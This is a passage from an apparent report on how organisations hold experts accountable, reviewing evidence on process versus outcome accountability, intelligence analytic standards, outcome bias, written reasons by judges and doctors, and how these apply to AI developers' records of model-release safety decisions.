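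The general direction of the findings is still plausible. It agrees with the tournament on complex tasks and with de Langhe's studies on simple sums, although Sluga's repeat of the phone task found only about half the original effect. But someone writing a rule should not use this meta-analysis to sort an organisation's decisions into simple and complex, particularly since some of the tasks it counts as complex take a student only a few minutes.

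### Following rules too closely or not closely enough

An organisation may do better to choose between process and outcome accountability according to the kind of mistake it most needs to avoid. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017), people learned to make predictions from several clues that were only partly reliable. Process accountability encouraged them to stick too closely to the rules they had, and outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far from those rules.

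An invented case shows why both are mistakes. A rule for predicting whether borrowers will repay is right 80% of the time, and the other 20% is chance that nobody can foresee. An analyst who always follows the rule is right 80% of the time. Another keeps trying to spot the exceptions and, in effect, departs from the rule at random in one case out of five. That analyst is right in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

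or 68% of cases. If this analyst answers for results, each unlucky miss is a reason to tinker further.

If the economy changes and the rule is then right only 40% of the time, an analyst who notices the change and predicts the opposite will be right 60% of the time. But an analyst judged only on following the rule has little reason to notice. Patil and her co-authors conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on how good the prescribed rules are and how much of the task is chance.

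The benefits also depend on the group's norms. Process accountability led to less excessive rule-following when those norms focused on the self, and outcome accountability led to less straying from the rules when they focused on other people.

In an earlier dissertation, *Systemic incongruity*, Patil (2014) developed a similar idea in two laboratory experiments. Groups with individualist values did best at avoiding both mistakes under process accountability, and groups with collectivist values did best under outcome accountability. In each case the assessment went against the group's habits. In a field study, supervisors whose values matched their type of accountability preferred either employees who conformed or employees who deviated, depending on the combination. Those whose values and accountability did not match had no detectable preference.

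If this holds more widely, the same rule could help one organisation and harm another. A research lab whose staff pride themselves on ignoring convention might benefit from having to explain how they followed an agreed method. A regulator that has long followed procedure might gain more from checking which of its past judgments proved right. This is a guess that extrapolates from laboratory groups to institutions, and it assumes that managers can tell what their own culture is like.

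### How detailed the standard should be

An organisation that assesses process must also decide how precisely to describe a good process. Detailed criteria should make decisions more consistent, because everyone applies the same test. But experts who can learn from the criteria what the audience wants could lose their reason to think hard.

Aleksovska, who led the review of 266 accountability experiments, tested both predictions in *Accountable for What?* (2021). In the main study, 151 public administration graduates, most of them working civil servants, read three proposals for reducing plastic waste. They recommended one and wrote a justification, knowing that researchers would read it. One group had no criteria and relied on professional experience, another had general criteria that needed interpretation, and a third had detailed, unambiguous criteria.

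The criteria had no clear effect on how long people took, how much they wrote or how complex their reasoning was. People with no criteria scored highest for complexity, as the social contingency model would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aleksovska also measured consistency, by how often two people in the same group chose different projects. Surprisingly, the group with no criteria was significantly more consistent than either group with criteria.

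Detailed criteria did not clearly stop people from following their own preferences either. They recommended their personal favourite project in 52% of cases with detailed criteria, 66% with general ones and 61% with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, with 84 students, the experimenter made a stronger demand by warning that some of them would have to explain their choice in front of the class. Students with detailed criteria wrote significantly shorter justifications than those with none, and again agreed with each other less. However, when Aleksovska asked whether there had been specific criteria to follow, the two groups gave similar answers, so the students may not have noticed the criteria. Neither experiment had enough participants to detect small effects.

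These results are evidence against the common assumption that writing more detailed criteria will make experts reach the same verdict. They don't show that criteria make decisions worse, because people can agree on the wrong project and Aleksovska had no right answer to check the decisions against. Before an organisation adopts a standard, it can test with little effort whether the criteria increase agreement, by giving the same old case to several experts, half of them with the criteria and half without, and seeing which half agrees more.

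## Assessing experts when outcomes are rare or late

Unlike the forecasters in the tournament, a safety team that decides a model can't replace a rare weapons expert may not find out for years, or ever, whether it was right. Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before AI developers did, and those in the United States assess their analysts almost entirely on process.

### The American standards for analysts

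In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law to make intelligence analysis more rigorous. The law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and set four standards for analysts' reports (Bishop 2024, *Benchmarking Best Practices*). Intelligence Community Directive 203 raised the number to eight in 2007 and nine in 2015. The directive is still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, and the Director last reapproved it in June 2023. Amendments since 2015 have made yearly training compulsory and given more independence to the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

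Under ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain their judgments are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. They should also address their readers' needs, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visual material where it helps.

Only the accuracy standard refers to results, and it requires analysts only to be as accurate as the available information allows. ODNI's rating scale for it (unclear, conditioned or unconditioned) describes how an analyst states a judgment, not whether the judgment came true. All the standards therefore hold analysts accountable for their process rather than their results.

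The directive makes later scoring easier because it assigns probability ranges to words. For example, "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Someone with access to old reports could check whether the events analysts called likely happened 55–80% of the time. The directive also forbids analysts to avoid a difficult judgment in order to reduce the risk of being wrong.

Each agency must review its own reports against the standards, and ODNI grades a sample from every agency on a four-point scale and reports the findings to Congress. Coverage has been uneven. The US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General (2023) found that Cyber Command had no internal review programme, and that new analysts there and at three other military intelligence organisations had missed training in the standards during the COVID-19 pandemic.

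### Whether reviewers agree

A process standard is of little use if two reviewers grade the same report differently. Researchers tested reviewers' agreement at the University of Melbourne by having 15 humanities graduates score 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The graduates used a lightly adapted version of ODNI's rating scale, without the standard on changes from earlier judgments. They first had two hours of training and practised until they seemed to agree on how to apply the scale.

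The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores due to differences between the reports rather than between the raters. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual convention. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Dropping the standard on visual material, which raters applied very inconsistently, helped nearly as much as doubling the number of raters.

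The researchers recommended at least three raters per report and expected real problems to be harder than the ones in their study. Experienced evaluators might agree with each other more than the graduates did after two hours of training, but an organisation that has one manager grade each decision record should assume that much of the grade depends on who the manager is.

Agreement among evaluators also doesn't show that analysts' conclusions are right. Bishop reports that grades have steadily improved, but the evaluators belong to the agencies that promote the standards, and better grades for sourcing or logic don't show that conclusions were right more often. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that the agencies may hold the world's largest collection of data for checking this. If the standards work, analysts with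 better process ratings should later prove more accurate. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, and they suspected that managers might give higher ratings to analysts they agreed with, which would make the process standard another reason to conform.

### Objections to scoring accuracy

The agencies have good reasons to be wary of scoring analysts on results. Tetlock and Mellers list seven common objections in their chapter on accountability systems, and some are hard to answer.

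Three of the objections arise because governments act on forecasts. A warning can prevent the event it predicts, which makes a sound forecast look wrong. People still argue about whether this happened with the Y2K computer bug. A bad forecast can also come true because someone acted on it. For example, if a government wrongly suspects a group of supporting the Taliban, harsh measures against the group can drive it to do so. And if analysts predict what will happen under one policy and the government chooses another, nobody can check the prediction.

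A partial solution is for experts to give a separate probability of the outcome under each policy, and to be scored only on the one for the policy the government adopts. But this doesn't work well for AI developers. If a company holds back a model because its assessors think it is dangerous, nobody learns what would have happened if it had been released. Scoring assessors on results would therefore reveal some of the dangers they missed but none of their false alarms, which would push them towards caution whether or not it was justified.

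Two other objections concern luck. An unforeseeable shock can make a careful analysis look foolish or a far-fetched theory look brilliant. A single outcome also can't show whether an analysis was sound, because events with a 10% probability sometimes happen. The reply to both is to judge analysts over many forecasts, where luck tends to even out.

Deadlines are a further difficulty. Suppose an expert thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would probably collapse within ten years, but not within five. It collapsed in 1991. The expert was wrong about the five years but much closer to the truth than most colleagues. A yes-or-no verdict can't reflect this, but probabilities can. If the expert had put the chance of collapse at 20% within five years and 60% within ten, the Brier scores would have been

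2 × (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28 and 2 × (1 − 0.6)² = 0.32

A colleague who said 2% and 5% would have scored 1.92 and about 1.81, both worse. Asking for several deadlines in advance also makes it harder for forecasters to claim afterwards that they were "just off on timing". This defence is easiest for people who never gave a number. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that *might happen* can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on the context.

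The last objection is that some mistakes are worth making. An analyst may exaggerate a grave threat because missing it would be far worse than a false alarm, and then defend the error as the right one. Tetlock and Mellers reply that analysts should estimate probabilities, and elected officials should decide how much each kind of error matters. A little algebra shows why exaggeration is unnecessary. Let M be the harm from ignoring a real threat, F the harm from acting on a false alarm, and p the probability that the threat is real. Acting is better when

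p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing the threat is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, officials should act whenever the probability of the threat is above 5%. An analyst who believes the probability is 8% can therefore say so and still prompt action. If the analyst says 50% to be safe, the analyst is making the officials' decision without their knowledge.

Tetlock and Mellers also suggest scoring forecasts with weights that reflect how officials value misses and false alarms. They admit that officials may refuse to choose the weights. Few politicians would want to say what chance of missing a nuclear attack is tolerable, but tolerating no chance at all means accepting unlimited false alarms. The leaders of an AI company might be just as reluctant to say how many harmless models they would hold back to avoid releasing one dangerous one.

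Without such an agreement, Tetlock and Mellers fear what they call accountability ping-pong. Critics blame an agency for missing a threat, so it issues more warnings. Then they blame it for false alarms, so it issues fewer. The agency keeps changing which mistakes it makes without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. It also learns to write vaguely, because nobody can prove a vague estimate wrong.

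People can cheat on accuracy scores too. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and payments to produce steady growth. Managers of analysts could add easy questions to raise the scores. Someone other than these managers should therefore choose the questions and compare the scores with those of a simple rule such as "nothing will change". Tetlock and Mellers argue that rough measures with known flaws are still much better than none.

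### When process becomes ritual

Process accountability can also be gamed. Tetlock and Mellers warn that it can become a bureaucratic ritual, in which colleagues approve each other's work and the paperwork exists mainly to deflect awkward questions from outside. Analysts may also put effort into looking rigorous to their superiors instead of working on the problem. Some reviewers may miss errors because they think alike, or keep quiet because someone senior has intimidated them.

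The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece, similarly warns that applying the American standards could become "performative". It criticizes the rules for formatting endnotes as almost as detailed as a publisher's style manual, while analysts get little guidance on making digital media useful. According to Bishop, many critics nonetheless agree that the standards improved on what came before. The standards probably improve the worst reports but do little for the best ones.

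Scoring at least some judgments on accuracy helps an organisation notice when its process has become a ritual. If people with excellent process grades do no better than the rest on questions whose answers are known, something is wrong with the grades. Accuracy scores also give dissenters some protection, because an analyst with a good record can point to it when managers call an unpopular forecast sloppy.

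### Reviewers who know the result

When an organisation reviews a decision after a disaster, reviewers may think they are assessing the process when they are reacting to the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by asking people to rate other people's decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Every participant read two versions, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died, with other cases in between.

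Participants rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the medical cases in this experiment, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success. The decision was equally good in both versions, because the odds were the same and participants had all the information the physician had.

Outcomes biased people's judgments of decisions even when they believed outcomes shouldn't count. The researchers asked eight of the 20 participants afterwards, and seven said they should ignore the outcome. Those seven still showed the bias, as did the four people who thought they had not considered the outcome. In a later experiment about gambling, people rated a decision to turn down a gamble lower if the gamble would have paid off.

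The first experiment had only 20 students, too few to settle much by itself. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it in a preregistered study with 692 people online and found that outcomes still affected ratings. Hindsight bias can add to the problem outside the laboratory, where reviewers are not given the odds.

Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A good decision record shows the reviewer what the expert knew, so it removes most of the reason to judge the decision by its result.

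Reviewers should assess the decision process before anyone knows the result. This is easy to arrange when outcomes are rare or late, because there is usually plenty of time. A company could have three reviewers grade the record of a release decision within a few weeks and keep the grades unchanged whatever happens later. It should also do this for ordinary decisions, since organisations seldom investigate decisions that turned out well and so learn mostly about those that turned out badly.

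When an incident forces a second review, reviewers could grade the file alongside files from similar decisions that ended well, without being told which is which. This won't work if the incident was in the news. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced hindsight and outcome bias. This exercise takes a few minutes and works even when everyone knows what happened.

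### How many outcomes it takes

An organisation that does score accuracy needs enough results to tell skill from luck, and the forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of how many. Over 135 questions, the average forecast of the outcome group beat that of the process group with a test statistic of t = 3.60. Both groups answered the same questions, so dividing t by the square root of the number of questions gives a standardised paired difference:

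d = 3.60 ÷ √135 ≈ 0.31

The average gap between the groups was thus about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the gaps on individual questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.31)² ≈ 82

resolved questions. (The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.) A company that makes six release decisions a year would need almost 14 years to collect that many, even if it eventually learned whether each one was right.

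Telling two individual experts apart may take even longer, because the tournament compared the averaged forecasts of large groups, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual forecasts. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the noise, so if the standardised difference between two experts were half that between the groups, it would take about 330 questions.

Rare events make matters worse. Suppose that each of 80 releases carries a 1% risk of serious harm. The chance that none of them causes any is

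0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

If no disaster occurs during the scoring period, an assessor who always put the risk at zero would get a perfect Brier score and beat a colleague who correctly said 1% every time. Scoring experts only on their accuracy about rare disasters could therefore reward complacency for much of their careers.

### Predictions that resolve sooner

The usual remedy is to score experts on many smaller predictions whose outcomes will be known soon. Before a release, a safety team could estimate the probability that outside testers will get past a given safeguard within 30 days, that the model will pass a test of dangerous knowledge, or that users will report a certain kind of misuse by the end of the quarter. Ten such questions per release would produce 80 results after eight releases. These would provide less evidence than 80 independent results, because a single surprise about a model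 could affect several answers.

These scores give experts feedback when events are too rare to provide it. Tetlock and Mellers cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein suggesting that people develop better intuitions when they get prompt feedback on recurring problems. Military planners get such feedback from drone strikes, but nobody gets it from a one-off event such as a dynastic succession in North Korea.

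Skill at small questions may not carry over to rare events. Tetlock and Mellers expect the best method or forecaster to vary with how common the event is, how stable conditions are, how far ahead the forecast looks, and whether it concerns one leader's decision or the fate of a whole country. They report that people's accuracy in political forecasting is consistent across contexts, but only weakly. People who become good at spotting rare threats may get worse at ordinary forecasts, because they learn to tolerate false alarms.

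An expert who is good at predicting next month's test results may have no special insight into whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A bad record is probably more informative than a good one. If a team is 95% confident in its predictions about tests it designed itself but is right only 70% of the time, its confidence about a danger nobody has seen deserves much less weight. Questions about steps toward the rare event, such as whether a safeguard will hold, are likely to be better substitutes than questions that are just easy to score, but the answers still wouldn't show how the steps would combine in a real attack.

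## Deciding what the record must ask for

When outcomes are rare or late, an organisation has to assess its experts mainly by what they write, which depends on the questions they have to answer. A form can require experts to defend the decision, to explain how they reached it, or to state what would show it wrong. Suppose an engineer concludes that a cracked bridge can reopen, although one of her four measurements is worrying. If she only has to defend the decision, she can list the three measurements that support it. If she has to explain how she reached it, she should also mention the worrying one and say why she discounted it. If she has to state what would show it wrong, she might write that the bridge must close again if the crack grows by two millimetres, which anyone can check by measuring the crack.

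Courts already differ in what a written judgment must explain. *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) compares the rules for criminal judges in the Netherlands and Germany. The Dutch Supreme Court has ruled that a written judgment need not reflect what the judges considered, as long as it contains evidence on which they could reasonably have based the decision. German judges must explain how they selected and evaluated the evidence, and address facts that point to a version of events they rejected. When two witnesses contradict each other, the judges must consider how both statements came about.

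### Three instructions in a murder case

In 2021 Maegherman and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. They gave 173 people a mock murder file and asked them to decide whether the defendant was guilty and explain their decision in writing. One group followed instructions based on the Dutch rules and had to defend the decision. Another followed the German rules and had to explain how they had reached it. Others had to apply falsification, looking for evidence that would prove a belief wrong. A control group received minimal instructions. Everyone saw the instructions before reading the file and expected a panel of professional judges to review the decision, so the groups differed only in what they had to write.

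People who had to explain or falsify used more of the evidence in the defendant's favour in their written decisions, while people who had to defend their decision did not. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how guilty they thought the defendant was, and the Dutch and German instructions led to similar conviction rates.

This is puzzling, because people who used more of the evidence in the defendant's favour were also more likely to acquit. One explanation is that people who already lean towards acquittal write down more of that evidence, in which case prompting others to mention it wouldn't change their minds. Another is that the experiment was too small. With about 43 people in each group, and if roughly half of them convict, the smallest difference in conviction rates that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

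2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 43) ≈ 0.30

or 30 percentage points. (The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance.) An instruction that changed one verdict in ten would probably have gone unnoticed.

Even if the instructions changed no verdicts, they produced more useful records. An appeal judge who reads only a defence of the verdict can't tell whether its author noticed the alibi. This is reason enough for an organisation that wants outsiders to be able to check its decisions to make experts explain them instead of defending them.

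### Asking what would show the decision wrong

People rarely look for evidence against their own view without prompting. A well-known puzzle uses four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to turn over as few cards as possible to test the claim that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would disprove the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is no use, because no letter there could disprove the claim. According to Maegherman, fewer than 10% of people usually get this right. In two surveys of Dutch judges, 32% and 22% did.

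The wording of the prompt seems to matter a good deal. In a 2009 experiment by O'Brien, which Maegherman describes, people who had to name a prime suspect partway through a case file then reasoned in a more biased way than people who had not named anyone. Asking them why their theory of guilt might be false countered the bias, but asking them to think of other explanations, such as a different culprit, did not. A box headed "alternatives considered" is close to the request that failed, since an expert can fill it with options that nobody took seriously.

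Experts can also believe they are considering alternatives properly when they are not. Dutch judges told Maegherman that they understood the importance of considering alternative scenarios, but their answers suggested that they mostly tried to confirm the prosecution's scenario and disprove the alternative. This does not protect them from favouring the scenario they started with. Experts should therefore have to state on the form the best evidence that their own decision is wrong.

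Giving reasons for and against may help experienced people only a little. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested this technique with 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden, who assessed how far an eyewitness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Both groups showed little bias on average. The technique helped only the professionals, and only slightly.

More elaborate methods can fail because people don't carry them out. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work, the analyst draws up a table with every possible explanation along the top and every piece of evidence down the side. The analyst marks which evidence fits which explanation, discards evidence that fits them all, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Discarding evidence that fits every explanation is a sensible way to handle irrelevant facts, because it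 can't help to choose between them. But when Maegherman and colleagues tried the method on a legal case, participants did not seem to follow the steps, despite explicit instructions. An expert is more likely to answer one pointed question properly than to complete an eight-step procedure.

Experts cannot consider evidence they never received, whatever the record asks them. Maegherman's interviews and survey suggested that the documents prepared for Dutch judges may omit information that favours the suspect. If one witness identified the suspect and another did not recognise him, the summary might mention only the identification. A safety team that works from a summary of test results has the same problem. It helps to ask what the expert would expect to find if the conclusion were wrong, and whether anyone looked for it. If the theory is that a suspect handled the victim, investigators would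 expect to find the suspect's DNA, and its absence counts against the theory only if someone took samples.

### Memos by auditors and regulators

Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) point out in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos* that most research on auditors has compared those who had to justify a judgment with those who didn't. They instead compared three kinds of memo: a supporting memo, which argues for the conclusion, a balanced memo, which covers both sides, and a component memo, which goes through the judgment item by item. The auditors assessed a company's control environment, the conditions that make its internal checks work or fail, in a case based on a real client that had suffered a fraud. The kind of memo could affect the judgments of the auditors who prepared it, whereas in the murder experiment the instructions had a detectable effect only on the text.

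Simply requiring a justification may not be enough, though. *Justification and Self Review* (2009) reports that inexperienced auditors' liking for a client influenced their assessment of the risk of fraud, even when they had to justify the assessment. An auditor who likes a client can easily find respectable reasons to trust them, and may even think likeability is a sign of honesty.

The wording of the demand may also explain why, in the Dutch bankruptcy experiments, accountable judges and lawyers were no more likely than the others to weigh the evidence in a connected argument. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, participants had to justify their advice using all the relevant information they could remember, and quite a few answered with bullet points. That is a reasonable response to the instruction. An organisation that wants experts to weigh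 evidence could ask them which piece counted most and whether they would have decided differently without it.

Extra time does not guarantee accuracy either. In those experiments, the students and regulators who spent longer on the task recalled more and connected their arguments better, but made no fewer mistakes. The judges' and lawyers' specialisms mattered too. Criminal lawyers judged the chief executive more harshly than the others did, and commercial lawyers more leniently, although the groups were small. Stating the expert's field on a decision record would take little effort and would give readers information that the reasons may not.

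### Judges who wrote their reasons first

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested whether writing reasons before the verdict changes the decisions of working judges in China. In the case they read, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the driver to pay for the victim's lost income, which he could hardly afford. All the judges gave both a verdict and reasons. Those who wrote their reasons first awarded 183,490 yuan on average, compared with 138,402 for those who gave the verdict first (p = 0.027, 74 judges). The judges who wrote their reasons first were also less confident in their decisions, at 56% compared with 69%.

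Liu counts the higher awards as better because they were closer to what the law required, but someone who thinks the law too harsh on poor defendants could disagree. Writing first moved judges away from sympathy and towards the rule, which is an improvement wherever the rule is right.

In another experiment in the same series, 44% of the judges who read legal arguments written in a more formal style convicted the defendant, compared with 69% of those who read a plainer version (p = 0.022). Liu interprets this as formal language making judges more cautious. The wording of a template could also change safety verdicts, and whoever writes it might never notice. To check, a company could have some assessors use a plainly worded version on the same past case and compare the verdicts.

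In contrast, telling judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously had no detectable effect. The comparison included only about 50 judges, and an anonymous discussion among students is a weak threat, so this result doesn't show that audiences are unimportant.

In a second series, Liu tested whether writing reasons protects judges from facts they know they should ignore. The participants were 145 judges attending training classes in Hangzhou, who used their own laptops and phones. They read about a case in which three men robbed a woman. She chased them in her car and hit their motorcycle, and one of them died. The judges decided whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and set a sentence. Half of them also learned that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, for which she would face a separate trial.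 The bribe had no bearing on self-defence, but it was likely to make judges dislike her.

Some judges decided straight away. Others had to write their reasons first, and others had to wait for one minute before they could decide.

| What judges did before deciding | Sentence if they knew of the bribe | Sentence if they did not | Time taken | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 206 seconds | 71.6% |
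| Wrote reasons | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 322 seconds | 64.4% |
| Waited one minute | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 284 seconds | 65.7% |

*Averages. Time and confidence cover both versions of the case.*

The bribe added 1.3 years to the average sentence when judges decided straight away, but only about a third of a year when they wrote or waited first. In a theft case, the extra fact was that the defendant had recently been in prison for the same offence, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. This added about a year under all three procedures. Writing seems to have reduced the influence of a fact that judges should have ignored without reducing the influence of one they should have used.

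The evidence for this pattern is limited. Each group had only about 25 judges, and the direct test of whether writing reduced the effect of the bribe was significant only at the 10% level. Liu declined to draw policy conclusions until others had repeated the work. The judges who waited without writing did about as well in sentencing as those who wrote, which suggests that the benefit comes from stopping to think. A compulsory pause takes less work than a memo, but it leaves no written reasons for others to read.

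These results seem to conflict with those of Tetlock and Boettger, whose accountable students gave more weight to irrelevant facts about Robert's tennis and love life. The difference may be that judges know from their training that a bribe has nothing to do with self-defence, whereas the students could imagine how tennis might affect someone's grades. If so, writing reasons helps people set aside an influence they already recognise as improper. A safety assessor knows that the launch date shouldn't affect the verdict, so writing the reasons first might help the assessor ignore it. It would probably help less with a thorough but irrelevant literature review, which looks like evidence. The auditors' results don't fit this explanation well, because auditors presumably know that liking a client shouldn't affect their judgment, yet having to justify that judgment didn't remove the influence.

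Whether experts write their reasons before or after deciding also affects what a reader can learn from those reasons. Liu describes an experiment by Spamann and colleagues in which judges were more likely to convict a defendant who showed no sympathy for his victim. The reasons they wrote after reaching a verdict discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's lack of sympathy. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges may use various legal techniques to justify a biased decision, so reasons written afterward can look fully professional.

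### Doctors who had to justify a prescription

The best evidence from everyday professional work comes from a randomised trial by Meeker and colleagues, published in 2016. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics can't cure. The trial involved 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All of them received teaching on the prescribing guidelines, and their practices then used none, one, two or all three of the following measures for 18 months:

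- Accountable justification. When a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for one, the computer prompted the clinician to enter a justification.
- Peer comparison. Clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of their peers.
- Suggested alternatives. The computer proposed other treatments.

According to Balbi, in *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% with accountable justification, from 20% to 4% with peer comparison, and from 22% to 6% with suggested alternatives. These figures greatly exaggerate the effect of the measures, because prescribing also fell in the practices that used none of them. A summary from AAFP, the American association of family doctors, gives the reductions relative to that control group: 7.0 points for justification and 5.2 for peer comparison.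 Inappropriate prescribing under justification fell by 18 points in all, so the control group must have improved by about

18 − 7 = 11 points

without any prompt. The figures for peer comparison imply almost the same number. More than half of the improvement therefore came from something else, perhaps from the teaching or from doctors knowing that researchers were watching them.

Suggesting alternatives did not significantly reduce prescribing compared with the control group. The AAFP summary concludes that information alone rarely changes behaviour, which may be true, but the trial is weak evidence for it. On Balbi's rounded figures, prescribing fell by 16 points both with suggested alternatives and with peer comparison, so the two measures may differ less than the significance tests suggest.

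The researchers then stopped the measures and checked again 12 months later. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports these rates:

| Practices | Rate when the measures stopped | Rate 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control | about 14% | about 12% |

When the measures stopped, practices with accountable justification were about 8 points below the control group. A year later they were only about 2 points below. The effect of peer comparison shrank less, from about 9 points to 6. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, said clinics might do well to keep the measures permanently, since they cost little.

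A justification prompt thus seems to work mostly while it is in place. If writing reasons had taught doctors to think differently about antibiotics, the change should have lasted after the prompts were removed. The prompts in the trial were still working after 18 months, which bears on Maegherman's worry that explaining decisions can become routine and lose its effect. But a one-line reason for a prescription takes much less effort than a reasoned judgment, so there was less for routine to weaken.

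Later research on children found similar results. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found more consistent reductions in prescribing from measures that included accountability and feedback than from training in communication, diagnostic tests or digital tools alone. Many programmes combined several elements, so the review can't isolate the effect of having to give a reason.

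### Decisions without a guideline

The antibiotic trial was for well-informed clinicians who didn't always follow the prescribing guidelines. Its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explains that most earlier campaigns had assumed that doctors prescribed unnecessary antibiotics because they hadn't heard of the guidelines. The trial's success therefore shows that requiring reasons can make experts act on a standard they already accept, but not that it helps them work out what the standard should be.

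The prompt may have worked because a small chore and a little embarrassment countered the pressure from patients who wanted antibiotics, rather than because it made doctors think. It appeared only when a doctor was about to depart from the guideline, so the easiest way to avoid typing was to prescribe nothing. An organisation can use this effect deliberately by demanding reasons only from people who depart from the default. If a company's rule is that no model is released before every planned test has finished, whoever wants to release early should have to write the justification. Requiring reasons from whoever wants to delay would instead speed up releases.

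This arrangement does harm if the default is wrong, and judgments about new dangers have no reliable default. When a safety team asks whether a model can replace a rare expert in biology, there is no guideline that its members know but neglect. Liu's experiment with judges doesn't settle the matter either, because the law specified which facts they had to ignore. The murder-case experiment is the closest to the safety team's task, since participants had to draw a conclusion from conflicting evidence. Its instructions improved the records but had no detectable effect on the verdicts.

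For a novel judgment, it seems best to make experts explain how they reached their conclusion and state what evidence would show it to be wrong. This mainly helps people who read the record, because a colleague can dispute the reasoning and a later reviewer can check whether that evidence has appeared. It may also improve the expert's judgment, but an organisation shouldn't rely on that or treat the completed form as a safeguard in itself.

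Records often have several audiences, which can make the questions harder to answer. A criminal judgment has to make sense to the victim's family and also withstand an appeal. An AI safety record might go to other researchers, who want to know about every doubt, and to the company's lawyers, who may prefer that nobody writes the doubts down. Accountable Governance, a research group's website, summarises an experiment with 270 Dutch regulators in which facing several audiences affected how likely they were to procrastinate or seek help. Conflicting demands had a stronger effect than the number of audiences. Two short documents for different readers may be easier to write honestly than one for everyone.

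### Letting someone else write the reasons

The benefit in Liu's experiments came from what judges did before they decided, so it matters who does the writing. In many courts the judge decides and a clerk drafts the opinion. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of the study of emotional bias, includes an experiment that imitated this arrangement and found that handing over the writing reinforced the judges' biases. A likely reason is that a competent draft makes a first impression look well founded, and the judge has not had to work through the arguments that don't fit.

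People can now hand over the writing of almost any decision to AI tools. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a court in Shenzhen, China, that may have been the first in the world to use a language model systematically to write its opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the result. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last. Deciding before giving reasons and having someone else write them both did badly in the experiments, and this process combines the two. Revising a draft may restore some of the lost thought. The article is a case study and doesn't compare the court's decisions with those of judges who wrote for themselves. Based on the evidence from clerks, outsourcing the writing probably removes its benefit to the decision and may do harm.

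AI-written justifications could also undo the kind of effect seen in the doctors. If a prompt asks why a patient with a cold needs an antibiotic, and an AI tool can supply a plausible answer in one click, the doctor can depart from the guideline without having to think of a reason. The number of completed justifications would stay the same, so a manager who counted them would not notice the problem.

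An expert could still use an AI tool, but would first write a few rough sentences giving the main reason for the conclusion and what would show it wrong, and save them with the date. The tool could then look for objections and missing evidence in the file, and the expert would answer these before deciding. If the tool later turned the notes into a readable document, the organisation could keep both, and a reviewer who found a persuasive argument in the document could check the notes to see whether the expert had thought of it.

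## What AI developers must record about safety decisions

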